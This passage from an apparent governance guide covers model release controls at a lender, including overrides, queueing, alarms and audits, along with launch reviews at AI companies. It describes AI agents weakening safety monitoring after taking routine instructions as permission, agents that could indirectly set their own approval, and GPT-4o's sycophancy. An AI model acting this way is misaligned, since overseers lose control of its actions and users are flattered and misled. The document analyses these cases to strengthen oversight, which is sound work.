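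On average, 1.5 per cent of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the 1.6 per cent for all changes. The lower rate doesn't prove that skipping steps is safe. The FCA pointed out that the problem being fixed often already had an open incident, so a failed repair may not have counted as a new one. Staff may also take more care in an emergency.

The lender could require two people for an override: the engineer on call, who requests it, and a duty manager from the risk department, who grants it. SLSA suggests a similar rule for deleting content from a code repository's history, in which an administrator and at least one other trusted person act together and the removal is logged. The lender also has to disable the administrators' bypass on GitHub, because otherwise one person can get the same result without leaving an override record.

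Each override should cover one digest, state the reason and expire after two days, so that a forgotten repair can't stay live. The pipeline should still run every automated check that takes only minutes, because hurried repairs are prone to new mistakes. When the override expires, the server returns to the last fully approved version. If that version has the original fault, applications go to underwriters until someone approves the repair.

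The regular approver reviews the change before the expiry date. She checks whether the emergency was real and whether the repair worked, then either approves the version properly or has it removed. If the same problem keeps causing emergency changes, such as a supplier's feed that breaks every month, the lender should fix it or plan the repair in advance.

Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, a bank can put a new model to urgent use before validation is complete if it sets suitable controls. The bank should also tell the relevant people about the model's limitations. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation. A lender following it should set its own, because managers have little reason to hurry the validator once a model is making money.

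### Permissions for AI agents

AI agents now do some of the work in these pipelines, such as editing data scripts and starting training runs. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Telling an agent not to change the approval gate is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent's account has the access to change it.

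An agent should have its own account, with permission to submit changes and read test results. It shouldn't be able to sign approvals, edit limits, grant overrides, move deployment aliases or change monitoring. The lender also has to check what the agent can do indirectly. In the Databricks job described earlier, an agent allowed only to create model versions could run code with the owner's permissions, and so might be able to set the approval tag.

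Giving agents their own accounts can weaken rules against self-approval. GitHub's setting blocks the user who started a deployment from approving it. If a developer tells an agent to start the deployment, the agent is the user who started it, so the developer may be able to approve his own change. The pipeline should record who instructed the agent and bar that person from approving the deployment.

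SLSA lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that copies code between repositories, from two-person review, provided that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent fits this description poorly, because its behaviour depends on what one developer types and on any text it reads while working. The lender should treat its changes like those of a new contractor and have someone else review them before they reach production.

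## Delay, workload and skipped gates

The lender can usually hold a release for a few days without much harm, because the previous version keeps running. But if approval requests arrive faster than people can review them, the queue grows, and teams start to bundle their changes or bypass the gate.

### Does outside approval make releases safer?

DORA bases its case against change advisory boards on its 2019 State of DevOps Report, which surveyed people who work in software about their own organisations. Outside approval was not associated with fewer failed changes, and teams that needed it delivered software more slowly. DORA prefers review by colleagues, supported by automated tests and monitoring. Teams also did better when members knew exactly which steps took a change from "submitted" to "accepted", so writing those steps down is an easy place to start.

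The survey relied on self-reports, and respondents who found a board irritating may have remembered it as slower than it was. Companies with fragile systems also have more reason to set up a board, so boards could be associated with poor performance even if they helped. The survey mostly concerned ordinary software, where a failed change usually means an outage, so a release that led to unfair refusals would probably have counted as a success.

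*The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that effective change management is correlated with better availability (the share of time a system is working), and that this was one of the strongest correlations in Forrester's research. But Forrester found no link between sending every change to a board and better availability, business results or failure rates. The report also notes that DORA compared centralised with decentralised approval and did not test whether a company needs a change process at all.

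The two sets of findings are fairly compatible, since both favour a change process and neither supports sending every change to the same committee. Forrester's correlation may also reflect reverse causation, because a company whose systems rarely fail is likely to consider its process effective.

This is a reason for the lender to let colleagues review the 290 routine changes, or leave them to automated checks. It is a weaker argument against independent validation of the model, which neither firm studied.

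### How waiting adds risk

A slow approval process encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. DORA expected these larger, less frequent releases to fail more often, and its data supported this.

Suppose the lender makes 25 changes a month and one in fifty contains a fault. A monthly release then has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one fault, and a quarterly release of 75 changes has a 78 per cent chance. The lender gets about six faults a year either way, but they are harder to find in the larger release. If a fault comes from two changes that work badly together, the team has 300 possible pairs to consider in the monthly release and 2,775 in the quarterly one. Rolling back the quarterly release would also remove all the sound changes in it.

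Delay also prolongs any fault in the version already running. If the current model wrongly refuses 167 people a month, it will wrongly refuse about 500 people while a repair waits three months for approval.

DORA warns that companies often respond to an outage by adding another approval. This lengthens the wait, which makes releases larger and may lead to another outage. DORA suggests making the regular process fast enough to handle emergencies too.

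Smaller releases have a drawback too, because each one needs some review. The lender's approver spends about three hours on each monthly version. If the lender retrained every week, she would need about 156 hours a year for these reviews, and she has 150 for everything. The lender could retrain weekly only if it let most versions through on automated checks alone.

### A queue of validation requests

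Suppose the lender's validators also review its fraud and marketing models, and can finish ten reviews a month. The simplest queueing formula gives the average time from request to decision, in months:

average time = 1 ÷ (reviews they can finish a month − requests a month)

| Requests a month | Share of time validators are busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
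| 6 | 60% | About a week | 1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | One month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | Two months | 19 |

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It treats the validators as one team that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that the rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle.

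A review takes three days on average. At nine requests a month, each request waits about 27 days before its review starts. At 9.5 requests a month, the total time doubles from about 30 days to 60, because the validators have so little slack that they take months to recover from a busy week. At ten requests a month, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies.

A request takes a week instead of a month because validators are idle 40 per cent of the time. A manager who sees that idle time may want to cut the team, but doing so would make requests take longer.

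Making reviews more uniform in length also reduces delay. If every review took exactly three days, the average time at nine requests a month would fall from a month to about 17 days. The lender can't make all reviews equally long, but a standard evidence page should prevent some of the longest ones.

Sorting changes by risk can reduce delay by a much larger proportion than it reduces the validators' workload. If three of the nine monthly requests are routine retrainings that automated checks can handle, the validators receive six, and the average time falls from a month to about a week. To get the same result by hiring, the lender would need enough staff for 13 reviews a month, 30 per cent more than it can handle now.

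That estimate is probably too optimistic, because routine reviews tend to be quicker. If the three routine requests take half as long as an average review, removing them frees less of the validators' time, and the average for the remaining six is about two weeks.

The lender could also keep all nine requests and let urgent ones go first. If three of the nine are urgent, they take about a week on average and the other six take about six weeks. The overall average stays the same. This suits a lender with a few real emergencies, but every team has a reason to call its own request urgent, so someone outside those teams should decide which requests are urgent.

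### Gates that teams skip

Some teams skip the approval queue. In September 2026, EY (2026) concluded from a survey of senior AI executives that companies were adopting autonomous AI faster than their controls could keep up. In October, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47 per cent of AI decision-makers in the survey knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster.

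The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these companies, 98 per cent had a formal AI governance policy, but 26 per cent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. Among companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92 per cent found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment.

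The 47 per cent figure represents about 95 people and counts any company that bypassed governance at least once, whether for one release in a hundred or every week. The true share could be higher, because respondents can report only the bypasses they know about. EY sells assurance services, so it benefits if companies worry about their controls, but executives have little reason to invent failures at their own companies. The stated motive was a deployment deadline, which is not the kind of emergency an override is for.

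An earlier EY poll of technology companies suggests that many projects never reach a gate. In March, EY (2026) reported that 52 per cent of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, and that 85 per cent of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. The 85 per cent figure does not necessarily mean that leaders oppose review, because a leader can reasonably reject "exhaustive" vetting and still want a solid review. The 52 per cent may include harmless projects, such as using a chatbot to summarise meetings.

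Companies also complain about delay. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reported in November that 96 per cent of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. This is a low bar, because any review that stops a project also slows it. The lender needs to know how long its reviews take and how often they change the outcome.

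### Gates that nobody built

Public code shows more directly what developers do, although it contains few of the pipelines that banks or hospitals use. Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, started with 53,925 projects that depended on one of eight MLOps tools. They removed tutorials, projects with little public interest and those not written in Python, which left 1,557, or 2.9 per cent. Of these, 969 used the tools in their code.

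Only 24 of the 969 projects ran one of these tools in an automated GitHub workflow, where a check could block a release. Developers mainly used the tools to record experiments. Of the 400 projects that used MLflow, a popular tool for tracking models, 189 used it for training and nine for validation. Of the two tools among the eight that specialise in testing and monitoring data and models, one appeared in 23 projects and the other in five.

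These numbers probably understate how many projects test their models, because a team can write its own tests or run its pipeline outside GitHub. Zampetti and colleagues suggest that missing features may have limited the use of tools such as MLflow in automated pipelines. For example, MLflow users asked for a way to start a GitHub workflow when someone marks a model for production.

Policy as code is similarly rare in machine learning. Foalem and colleagues studied 399 projects with machine-readable rules and classified about 1 per cent, or roughly four, as MLOps projects. Documentation projects made up 37 per cent and software tools 32 per cent. The low MLOps share isn't surprising, because most of the policy engines they looked for were built to control cloud servers. But a lender that wants to write its release rules in Rego will find few public examples to copy.

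Even developers who measure fairness often fail to keep the results. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 projects chosen for showing an interest in responsible AI in their code or discussions. Of 5,733 calls to specialised libraries, 89.3 per cent concerned privacy and 2.1 per cent fairness. The projects did not log measures such as the difference in outcomes between groups. The study also surveyed practitioners about what they should log, but only 22 replied, so their support for its proposals is weak evidence.

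Approvers at a gate need logs so they can compare new results with earlier ones. If the lender calculates the approval rate for under-25s in May and discards it, nobody can tell in June whether the rate has fallen unless the team reruns the May version.

A 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues found few tests of such controls in real production and offers some explanations for the gap. Developers readily adopt tools that help them straight away and need only a few lines of code, but they resist tools that require them to restructure the pipeline. Many organisations also have no clear owner for this work and give staff little incentive to do it. Some of the studies in the review suggest adding controls as a project matures, so that an early experiment has to pass only a few and a system close to release has to pass them all. This could work for the lender, provided an experiment can't go into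 live use without someone deciding that it is mature enough.

### Alarms that people stop reading

Monitoring can overload staff, just as approval requests can. One study in the review by Nirujan and colleagues found that badly calibrated monitoring produces many alarms and little guidance on which ones matter. Practitioners lose trust in the alarms, and some teams ignore them or switch the monitoring off, a problem known as alert fatigue.

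Suppose the lender tests 50 inputs for drift every day, and each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Staff will receive about 75 false alarms a month. If one real fault a month also sets off an alarm, only one alarm in 76 will signal a real fault. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the false alarms to one or two a month, which makes a real fault easier to notice. The lender would then detect small shifts later or miss them, but staff would also miss them if they had stopped reading the alarms.

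Nirujan and colleagues point out that engineers who receive an alarm need to know what changed, why, how serious it is, which part of the pipeline caused it and what to do about it. This information is harder to piece together when separate monitoring tools cover separate parts of the pipeline, as they often do. If a branch starts sending monthly income in the annual-income field, one tool may report a fall in income, another a rise in the debt-to-income ratio, and a third a drop in approvals. Three people could then investigate the same error separately. The lender should group alarms that begin at about the same time and send them to one person, along with the most recent changes to the pipeline.

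Each alarm also needs an owner who can change its limit. If an alarm has gone off twenty times and nobody has needed to act, the owner should recalibrate or remove it. But an alarm that has never gone off may still be useful if it detects something rare and serious, such as a sudden stop in approvals.

### More changes from AI coding tools

AI coding tools produce changes faster than people can review them. According to The Stack, Alphabet's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that agents wrote about half of the company's code. If changes double and the number of reviewers stays the same, the queue calculation also applies to code review.

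In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's retail site, Techzine relayed a Financial Times report that the company's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false, and Fortune (2026) also reported its position that it required no such sign-off. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

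However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw an internal draft that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and a later version without that reference. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site.

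The friction was reportedly a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that engineers had to document changes and get two reviews before deploying them to 335 critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* described the reset as temporary, while the company worked on longer-term safeguards.

The reported reset has a more sensible scope than the sign-off that Amazon denied, because it depends on what a change could damage rather than who or what wrote it. Once AI tools have a part in most changes, a rule for "AI-assisted" changes covers nearly everything, including spelling corrections. Such a rule also relies on engineers to admit that they used AI. It could easily have missed the one incident in which Amazon acknowledged that AI played a part, since the AI gave advice and a person acted on it. Amazon said its systems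 had let one engineer's error spread too far. Limiting how much a single change can affect would address that problem more directly than requiring another approval.

A second review also adds to the workload. Suppose a team works eight hours a day, can do ten reviews in that time, and receives 4.5 changes a day. With one review per change, each review takes about an hour and a half, including the wait. With two, the team has nine reviews to do a day, and each takes a full working day, including the wait. A second review may be acceptable for 90 days on critical systems, but requiring one permanently for every change would recreate the delays that boards cause.

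The Financial Times linked a disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, to an AI agent. AWS denied that the agent was to blame but introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after the disruption, as The Stack reported. AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

In October, Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. The announcement, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), stresses that outcomes matter more than the tools an engineer uses. None of these accounts compares outages before and after the reset, so it is unclear whether the second review prevented any.

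Volunteers who maintain open-source software face the same high volume of contributions with fewer staff. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found rules on contributors' use of AI in 245 of 2,000 popular projects (about 12 per cent). The true share is uncertain because the search relied partly on the word "policy" appearing in the files that instruct coding agents.

The 2024 and 2025 editions of DORA's survey linked wider use of AI with less stable delivery. The 2024 report suggested that AI makes it easy to write more code at once, so changes grow larger. The lender can limit the size of changes sent for review, whoever wrote them, and have developers split up larger ones.

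### What to measure

DORA recommends tracking the time that changes spend waiting for approval and the share that need it, broken down by risk. The lender could add overrides and returned requests:

| Measure | At the lender | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time by risk tier | Days from request to decision, including requests still open | Low-risk changes wait as long as high-risk ones |
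| Share of changes that need a person | 22 of 312, or 7 per cent | The share rises, but people rarely refuse or amend anything |
| Emergency overrides | Number a year, with the reason for each | Most happen just before a deadline |
| Requests returned for missing evidence | Share of all requests, by missing item | The same item is missing every month |

The average wait doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. In the queue with nine requests a month and an average wait of one month, half the requests take less than three weeks, but one in ten takes more than ten weeks. Developers will remember the ten weeks when they decide whether to ask for approval next time. The lender should report the median wait and the wait for the slowest tenth of requests in each tier. It also has to include open requests, because a request that has been open for months doesn't appear in the figures for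 completed reviews.

A small yearly count of overrides can rise by chance. If the lender normally has 10 overrides a year, chance alone would produce 15 or more in about one year in 12. The reasons for the overrides are more informative than the total, since five releases that skipped review to meet a sales target are a worse sign than 15 that skipped it to make real repairs.

The lender should look at waiting time alongside the share of planted faults the approver catches. If waits halve and that share drops from 60 to 30 per cent, approval is faster mainly because the approver is checking less.

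Returned requests can take up a lot of validators' time. Suppose teams submit 7.2 new requests a month, and validators send back one request in five because evidence is missing. Each returned request rejoins the queue, so validators handle nine a month. The average time from first submission to final decision is then about 38 days, compared with 11 if every request arrived complete. This assumes that a returned request takes as long to review as any other, which overstates the delay if validators notice the missing evidence on the first page. The pipeline can reject any request with a missing file before it enters the queue.

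## Launch reviews at large AI companies

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use, so a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is not in itself a high-risk system. If the lender built its credit score on such a model, the lender would have a high-risk system, and the model's developer would have separate duties. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model released in September refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a Californian transparency law.

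Large AI companies are useful to study because their release decisions are unusually well documented. They publish test results and sometimes explain why a release went wrong.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through a review with four main parts:

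- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of tasks to measure skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. The results were generally good.
- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.
- Expert testers spent a lot of time talking to the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
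- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version. They seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company had good metrics but also a vague doubt about the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

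The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

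By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not working as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore had the faulty version for four or five days.

### When the tests leave out the fault

xAI's prompts went live without a proper review, whereas OpenAI reviewed its update and approved it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to help judge it, so the A/B test partly measured whether the training had worked. A larger test would probably have made things worse by giving OpenAI more confidence in the same misleading result.

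The lender could make the same mistake by choosing between versions based on the satisfaction scores of people who received a loan. A version that lent too much would score well at first because the borrowers who couldn't repay wouldn't know it yet. The survey would also exclude applicants who were wrongly refused.

The expert testers were the only part of the review that picked up the problem, but this doesn't prove that a tester's hunch should stop a release. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers express doubts about 60 per cent of the bad ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. A doubt then means there is a one in four chance that the update is bad:

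(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25 per cent

That is too low to cancel an update but high enough to justify holding it for a couple of days. In that time, the testers could collect the conversations that bothered them, and the team could run the same prompts through the old and new versions. The team might then be able to measure what had been a vague doubt.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It also promised to block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

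The new tests should make another sycophantic update easier to catch, but they won't help much with a fault nobody has thought of. The rule on qualitative evidence is more useful for such faults, because it allows someone to refuse a release without a failed test. But OpenAI's account doesn't specify how strong the doubt must be or whose doubt counts, so good test results could still outweigh a tester's objection.

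### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta's product reviews cover changes to apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp, most of which aren't high-risk AI systems. Reviewers consider whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Mistakes could also have legal consequences, because the US Federal Trade Commission has supervised Meta since 2012 and fined it $5 billion in 2019.

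People carried out almost all of these reviews until 2025. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, described Meta's plan to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then verify that it had met those requirements before launch.

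People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or where the team wanted more feedback, but human review would no longer be the default. According to the documents, the product team would decide whether to request it. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland.

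Meta cited speed and consistency as its reasons for the change. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that it would "simplify decision-making". The company told Fortune (2025) that it used technology for low-risk decisions and relied on people for novel or complex issues. It told NPR that it audited the automated decisions.

Critics doubted that product teams could recognise the risks. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. Allyn and Bond add that product teams' performance is measured partly by how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The privacy group EPIC argued that a risk assessment has to consider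 the social context of a product's use as well as its technical design. Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic and thought that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI in its reviews, with people to check it.

Meta disputed NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said people write the rules and software then applies them, for example by requiring a new product to delete data after a set time. Anything the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, goes to a person.

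NPR and Sherman use "decision" differently, so their accounts are partly compatible. If a person has written a rule on deleting data, software can apply it without much judgement. But something still has to determine which rules apply to a project, and in the process NPR described, that depends heavily on the product team's questionnaire answers. If a team doesn't realise that a new feature reveals where teenagers live, it won't mention this, and the software may have nothing to flag. This is why the lender doesn't let developers choose the risk category of their own changes.

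EMARKETER relayed a report from the news site The Information that privacy staff might also lose authority over decisions to delay launches. In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on a New York Times report. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would continue to review products with high or novel risks. The Week also mentioned reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing development.

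Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that AI does a first pass of risk review in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest questions. The software can fill in documents and look for problems while engineers are still writing code. Protti wants manual work to be the fallback. Meta conducts about 1,800 reviews a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. Senior experts decide cases that the existing requirements don't cover, and Meta turns their decisions into new requirements.

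If Meta automated 90 per cent of those reviews, people would handle about 180 a month and software about 1,620. If the software were wrong 1 per cent of the time, it would make about 16 wrong decisions a month, each of which could affect a very large number of users before an audit found it. Protti reports that the program identifies risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but he gives no error rate. People also make mistakes, especially when they complete the same forms thousands of times, so the automated process could be better than the old one. Meta could test this by sending a random sample of projects through both.

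### Who decides at four companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each have a written framework for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, and if a model reaches one, the company must have particular safeguards in place before release. The table uses the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. For Anthropic, it combines the September 2026 system card with the decision-making rules in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

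| Company | Thresholds set beforehand | Who decides | Who can object | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The board can reverse a decision | System cards for major launches |
| Anthropic | Two levels for chemical and biological weapons; two threat models for AI autonomy | Chief executive and a designated officer for the policy | Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously | A system card with each model; regular risk reports with some passages removed |
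| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation | Internal governance bodies | Those bodies can reject the safety case, the written argument that a release is safe enough | Model cards and some separate safety reports |
| Microsoft | Risk ratings from low to critical for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff can report concerns anonymously; the board has oversight | Model documentation and a yearly transparency report |

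All four leave the final decision to people inside the company, usually senior executives. A chief executive is harder to overrule than the weak approvers described earlier, but is also responsible for revenue and therefore among the least independent approvers. Reporting channels only partly make up for this, because an employee who reports a concern cannot hold the release while someone investigates.

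The thresholds also cover only a small part of what can go wrong. GPT-4o's sycophancy would not have crossed any threshold in the table, because it doesn't make it easier to build a weapon. The lender has a similar gap if it stops releases only for fraud or large losses, because unfair refusals would never stop one.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for organisations that pass a verification process. In the lender's terms, Anthropic approved the release with limits on use.

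Anthropic first had to judge whether the model had crossed either of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which are defined in the September system card for the previous version. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

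Anthropic had set some benchmarks for the CB-1 threshold in advance. It considered a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. In a third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' screening. It met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, well short of the level for even low concern. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether the model had crossed CB-1, so it treated the threshold as crossed and applied the safeguards.

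CB-2 depends more on judgement. In September, experts rated Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. In a separate exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' plans from general biologists' plans, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

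The crop exercise is some evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise. But the specialists weren't necessarily among the world's best, and planning a defence is different from building a weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because the model produced few new ideas, judged its own plans poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Anthropic still kept the stricter biology safeguards.

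Mythos 5.2 did somewhat better in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main results of two new team exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the model apparently saved them more than two weeks. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. However, no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still rated its ideas as newer than they were.

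Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have changed the decision. He also doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability, because each model is only a little better than the one before and someone may later find a way around a model's weaknesses.

His first question matters more for designing a gate. The published reasons explain why Mythos 5.2 fell short, but a reader can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 or 8 would have been enough. Anthropic could write down a provisional rule before testing the next model. For example, if any plan scored at least 6 for feasibility, the company would treat CB-2 as crossed unless it published a reason not to. The number would be partly arbitrary, and executives could still depart from it, but they would have to do so openly.

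Launch reviews also have to treat safeguards as part of the release. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Such a change can affect the public's access to dangerous help as much as a new model does, even though the weights stay the same. To judge it, an approver needs to know how many harmful requests now get through, as well as how many harmless ones the filter no longer blocks.

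### Can a review withstand commercial pressure?

The dispute over these reviews intensified in autumn 2026. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI reported on its models' safety, so his criticism deserves some weight. But one resignation can't establish how often commercial pressure changed a decision, and a general assurance from the company can't either, since OpenAI has obvious reasons to defend its process. OpenAI could support its reply by publishing a list of the launches it has delayed or refused, with the reasons.

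Critics can also point to decisions that fell close to a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that greatly speeds up research, including AI research. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold, partly because it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the company's pace of AI progress. Days before Mowshowitz wrote about the November release, METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

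As with the fall in approvals in the lender's June results, the evidence doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below the limit, so the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic treated an uncertain result as over the limit for CB-1 but as under it for AI research, although its September decision on AI research also relied on the model not being close to replacing its researchers.

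Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. Such updates can be worthwhile, since they may make a threshold stricter or clearer. But a company that can rewrite a threshold while training its next model has more freedom than the lender's developers, who need the validator's approval to edit a limit.

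Companies also appear to put safety ahead of sales sometimes. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected customers. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the only earlier model withheld from the public in this way was OpenAI's GPT-2, and that general access to Mythos would have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all major software. Anthropic also accepts that Fable's filters block some harmless work, which annoys paying customers.

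These decisions show that a company can hold a model back when the danger is obvious and severe. They are weaker evidence about borderline cases, where the harm is uncertain but holding the model back would certainly lose sales. The GPT-4o update was a borderline case, and OpenAI released it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument for this clause is that holding back does little good once the danger exists elsewhere. The objection is that if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

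## Auditing the gates

An auditor has to find out whether the lender's gates could stop a bad release if everyone followed the rules (design effectiveness) and whether they worked every time they should have (operating effectiveness). A gate that lets developers approve their own models is badly designed, even if it works as intended all year. Banning self-approval fixes that flaw, but the ban didn't operate effectively if an administrator switched it off for two weeks in March.

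The auditor examines the gate's design first, because checking a year of releases against a rule is of little use if the rule couldn't have prevented harm. He reads the policy, follows one release from request to production, and then tries to defeat the gate in a copy of the pipeline. He submits four models that the pipeline should block: one with no approval, one that its own author approved, one with a missing fairness result, and one whose files changed after approval.

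Many software suppliers give customers an audit report called SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how those controls operated over a period. If the supplier of the payslip reader has only a Type 1 report, the lender learns almost nothing from it about how the supplier released last year's updates.

### Working back from production

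To test whether the gates worked in practice, the auditor needs a complete list of the model versions that ran, and should get it from the production servers. A list drawn from the approval records would omit version 1.4, which went live without approval.

The auditor can check that the list of models is complete by comparing the servers' records of every model they load with the decision log, which should record the digest of the model that scored each application. If he groups the year's 200,000 decisions by digest and finds a digest that isn't in the servers' records, an unlisted model scored those applications. He needs similar lists for prompts, settings and document indexes.

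He then matches each item to an approval by digest and time. A few weeks of records might look like this:

| What ran | Went live | Approval on record | Result |
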